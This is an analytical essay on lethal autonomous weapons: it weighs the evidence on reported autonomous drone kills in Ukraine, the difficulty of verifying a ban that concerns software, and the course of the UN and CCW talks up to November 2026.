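Several outlets have reported the story, but all rely on Kokhanovskyy, who builds such drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. Even he did not describe anyone seeing the deaths. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), which drew on a report by Ars Technica, piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead soldiers. It is an inference that the autonomous drones killed them, and on such a violent front they could have died another way. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the trial as unconfirmed in August.

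The trial is therefore weak evidence for the military case. Nobody has reported how many of the ten drones hit anything, or how a team of pilots would have done in the same place. The trial seems to have happened only once. The danger of hitting Ukrainian troops, or Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, could explain that as well as any advantage in keeping people in the loop. One academic therefore went too far in concluding from the single trial that keeping people in the loop must work better, a view Tom's Hardware reported from New Scientist. Azhnyuk's distinction fits the facts better. He told the Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but mass deployment was nowhere in sight.

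The second case has much better evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the station and left it to pick the exact target there, most likely the propane tanks.

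Ukrainian investigators had several reasons to think so, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas, the group of about six that included this one transmitted no radio signals, and each carried a small Nvidia computer. The computer was not encrypted, and investigators said they could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and the code showing which objects it had learned to attack. The Times photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza also noted that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The account of that drone's software comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Ruberry (2026) reported the story for Semafor in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* but relied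 on the Times, so that report does not independently confirm the account.

Whether this was an autonomous weapon again depends on the definition. It was one by the Red Cross's test, since the software chose which tank to hit. The Pentagon could arguably call it semi-autonomous, because people had selected the station and the drone only chose among the objects there, like the drone sent to five tanks at a crossroads. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) used both incidents to call for a treaty in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, and wrote that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". That is true of the three people killed, but it understates the operators' role, since they chose a petrol station in a city.

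The software also does not appear to have mistaken anyone for a target. The drone failed to clear a building on its way, and a badly flown piloted drone might have done the same. Propane tanks are also easy to recognise, because they have a distinctive shape and don't move. The attack was so dangerous because of its location, which people chose. Local air-defence officials said Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment offices.

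This bears on Joshi's distinction between open ground and cities. He asked when autonomy would be good enough for a city, which depends on who is judging. An army that cares about civilians may wait many years, while one that doesn't can use the technology without waiting for it to become more accurate. The Economist made this point in June 2024, when it wrote that false positives were "not a big concern" for a Russian army that had bombed more than 1,000 Ukrainian health facilities. Russia also had military reasons to try it. Pilots have become prime targets in this war, and Kramer noted that a drone of this kind doesn't need one. It can also be more accurate than a drone programmed only to hit a set of coordinates. Some experts told him that weapons should in future be required to carry such software, because an ordinary shell can't detect what it is about to hit. That argument has some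 force when the alternative is shelling the same place, but much less if cheap autonomous drones let an army attack places it would otherwise have left alone.

Joshi is not known to have commented on either case. His farewell essay came out on 28 May, 13 days before New Scientist's report, and dealt with autonomy only in passing. It did warn against crediting weapons with "the advantages that accrue to the systems which use them best", a warning that applies to both sides of the argument. For example, a drone that finds its own target still depends on someone knowing where to send it.

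Ukraine has gone further than its one reported trial. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told the Times in July that the country was testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. According to Tom's Hardware, officials have also been discussing with defence companies how to loosen the ban on fully autonomous attacks.

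## Bans, codes of conduct and the UN talks, 2019 to November 2026

Ukraine can loosen its ban on fully autonomous attacks because it set the rule itself, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. When Joshi surveyed the diplomacy in his January 2019 briefing, about two dozen states wanted a treaty banning "fully autonomous" weapons before armies adopted them. Most were "military minnows like Djibouti and Peru", he wrote, although Austria carried some diplomatic weight. None of the two dozen had an arms industry that stood to profit from the weapons. America, Britain and Russia opposed a ban. China said it supported a ban on using the weapons, but not on developing them. France and Germany opposed a ban for the time being and wanted a code of conduct that left room for national interpretation. India had not committed itself because it feared a treaty that would shut out latecomers,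 as the nuclear one had.

The opponents argued that existing law was enough. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid attacks in which the risk to civilians outweighs the military advantage. States are also supposed to review new weapons against those rules. Some people went further and argued that machines might obey the law better than soldiers. Joshi's example was a Samsung sentry gun, once deployed on the border between the two Koreas, that could recognise raised hands and a dropped weapon as surrender. He asked how long an embattled army would leave that restraint in place.

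Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a human life, so letting it kill fails to respect human dignity. Joshi called this "a strong argument, but hardly legally watertight". Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, took the same position in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), calling the matter a moral red line. If they are right, Keith Dear's test, whether machines make fewer mistakes than people, is irrelevant. But their argument applies only to machines that kill people, not to a drone that destroys an unmanned radar.

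### Why compliance is hard to check

Horowitz gave Joshi a more practical objection. The difference between a Reaper, the American drone that a remote pilot flies and fires, and an autonomous version is "software, not hardware". He thought compliance with a ban would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques".

Those techniques work best on large objects that stay the same, such as missiles, which inspectors can count. They would work less well if a country owned 1,000 armed drones that needed a person to approve each attack. Inspectors could read the code on every drone and find it in order, but an update the next day could remove the approval step without changing how the drones look. To catch this, inspectors would need continuing access to the software, which armies keep secret partly so that enemies cannot learn to fool it.

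The Harop is harder still, because its buyers can use it autonomously or not. An inspector who found its autonomous software would still not know how its owner meant to use it. Joshi made this point himself, writing that it is fairly easy to decide whether a landmine falls under the treaty that bans them, but that whether a Harop is autonomous depends on the software it is running at the time.

Wreckage can sometimes reveal that a weapon was autonomous, as missing antennas and unencrypted computers did in Zaporizhzhia. But that evidence came only after the attacks, and an army that wanted to hide a weapon's autonomy could encrypt the computer and fit an antenna it didn't use.

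Rules can still be worth having without inspectors. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians has none, and many armies try to obey it. But obeying that ban rarely causes an army to lose a battle, whereas giving up a weapon that resists jamming might. A government is much less likely to give up such a weapon if it can't tell whether its enemy has done the same.

### The newspaper's preferred plan

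An unsigned leader in the same issue gave The Economist's collective view. It backed a Franco-German proposal that stopped short of a ban. Countries would share more information on how they assess new weapons, let others observe demonstrations, and agree a code of conduct for developing and using such weapons. The newspaper admitted that the plan would not halt autonomous weapons, but thought it "realistic and sensible".

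The plan's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on inspections. But it offers little reassurance, because foreign observers at a demonstration see only how a weapon behaves with the software loaded that day.

The leader added two principles. The first was that the farther or longer a weapon may roam, the more important it is that a person can supervise it and step in, and that the weapon should hold fire or return if its radio link fails. The second was that people should be able to understand how a machine reached a decision when something goes wrong. The war in Ukraine has made the first principle look like a military disadvantage, since a drone that came home whenever a jammer cut it off could not hunt for targets behind the jammers. Holding fire or returning is still sensible over a city, but an army that followed this rule on open ground would give up autonomy where it is most useful.

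Joshi has made no known statement for or against a ban, or about the UN talks of 2025 and 2026. Schneider's list, in *ChinaTalk*, of the main subjects of the second part of his 2025 conversation with Joshi and Horowitz includes neither. The closest statement in Joshi's own work is in the 2019 briefing, which allowed that agreements to limit the use of these weapons "might be desirable" but predicted that they would be "very difficult to enforce". That view is consistent with either supporting or opposing a ban.

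### Events overtake the debate

Five years later The Economist was gloomier about the diplomacy. *An AI-assisted general staff may be more important than killer robots* (2024), the online version of *Model major-general*, judged that "all these debates are being superseded by events". Diplomats had argued for years and still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was. Russia and Ukraine paid little attention to whether a drone counted as "autonomous" or merely "automated". They wanted weapons that could evade jamming and destroy as much armour as possible. The paper thought Ukraine was not much worried about mistaken strikes either, because it was fighting for survival. NATO countries also had to consider that they might one day fight a Russian army with extensive experience of AI weapons, and China was pursuing many of the same technologies as America.

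Those are good reasons to doubt that the strongest armies would accept a ban, but weaker evidence that rules have no effect in wartime. Ukraine still had its own ban in 2026, while fighting for survival. An army's indifference to how autonomous weapons are defined also matters less if a treaty prohibits only particular uses, as the talks have moved towards doing.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

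On 2 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to the American Society of International Law's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*. The resolution raised the possibility of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others, and arranged talks in New York. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), published after an earlier committee vote, noted that these would be the first talks on the subject to include all states.

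JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their operators cannot predict and those that deliberately target people. The ICRC says its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". For other autonomous weapons, a November 2024 draft by the CCW's expert group suggested limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks. Armies would avoid using the weapons where civilians are concentrated, and operators would be able to switch them off.

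Under rules like these, an army could keep using the Harop against air-defence radars, within limits on where and how long it flies. The Ukrainian drones in the reported trial near Bakhmut would be illegal if they were free to attack soldiers. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was probably looking for propane tanks, so the ban on targeting people might not cover it, but a firm limit on attacks in populated areas would. The rules would still not cover Lavender.

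Zaporizhzhia also supports the case against a treaty. Existing law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilian objects, and an army that ignores that rule may well ignore a new one. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross, argue that without specific rules too much depends on how each state interprets the general ones. In 2023 they called for a treaty by the end of 2026. The Economist's 2019 leader had raised a good example of this problem, the question of how long a drone may hover, free to strike, before it has escaped the control of the people who sent it. A treaty could set a time limit, which the laws of war do not. That would help an army that wants to comply, and its lawyers, much more than it would restrain one that doesn't.

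This approach has some appeal even to people who doubt a ban is possible. Paul Scharre, whose book on autonomous weapons Joshi cited in 2019, warned at the time of a "flash war", in which automatic systems react to one another and escalate before anyone can intervene. He later told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a total ban was unlikely but that "circuit breakers", like those that automatically halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast, were vital. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* also urged governments to abandon a "ban or bust" mentality.

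Officials from 96 countries attended the informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The next resolution sent the work back to Geneva, calling on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the resolution that November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. A year earlier the same committee had voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. Support was still overwhelming, but a single objection can block a decision in the CCW.

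### The Geneva conference

By then France and Germany had changed position. On 22 October 2026 they joined 48 other states in asking the CCW for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report. The group, led by Ireland, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol, or supplementary treaty, by that year's annual meeting. Joshi's remark that a ban's supporters had no arms industry to lose does not fit this coalition; France, for example, was leading work on an experimental robot warplane when he wrote. But the coalition was asking for something easier to accept than the ban he had described. America preferred to leave controls to individual states, and Britain did not sign.

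The conference opened on 16 November. In a video message Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. America then proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines, NPR reported.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a legal advocacy group that wants a treaty, and part of his account concerns closed meetings. Early in the week, he wrote, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday it proposed a "framework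 protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. During the night the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.

At about two in the morning the text still committed states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three both were gone, and states would only "elaborate" an instrument, by consensus.

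ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that nations agreed to two more years of talks on a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

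Deen's "dead end" is a little too strong, because the instrument could still become a binding protocol. But Russia and America would both have to agree to what they resisted in November, and the wording gives them no new reason to do so.

### Leaving the consensus forum

Some advocates had given up on the CCW well before this. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) complained that CCW meetings since 2014 had not produced even voluntary commitments, and proposed negotiating a treaty elsewhere. Løvold drew the same conclusion from the November conference.

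Their precedent is the landmine treaty. After CCW talks in 1996 failed to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada invited willing governments to write their own ban, which no opponent could veto, and they signed it in Ottawa the following year. But America, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, began to withdraw. This roughly fits General Barrons's expectation that countries fighting for survival would drop restraints they had accepted in safer times.

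A further problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which Joshi identified, is that a banned drone can look exactly like a permitted one. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that criminals and other non-state groups can easily buy such weapons or even make them. She meant this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to expect less from a treaty, since these groups would not sign it.

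Even so, a treaty without the most reluctant powers could bind a good part of the world's arms industry if France, Germany and Italy joined. The ICRC argues that binding rules would also give developers clarity and spare them costly redesigns. But those three governments asked in October for a mandate inside the CCW, and calling for talks there does not commit them to a treaty that the United States, their ally, rejects.
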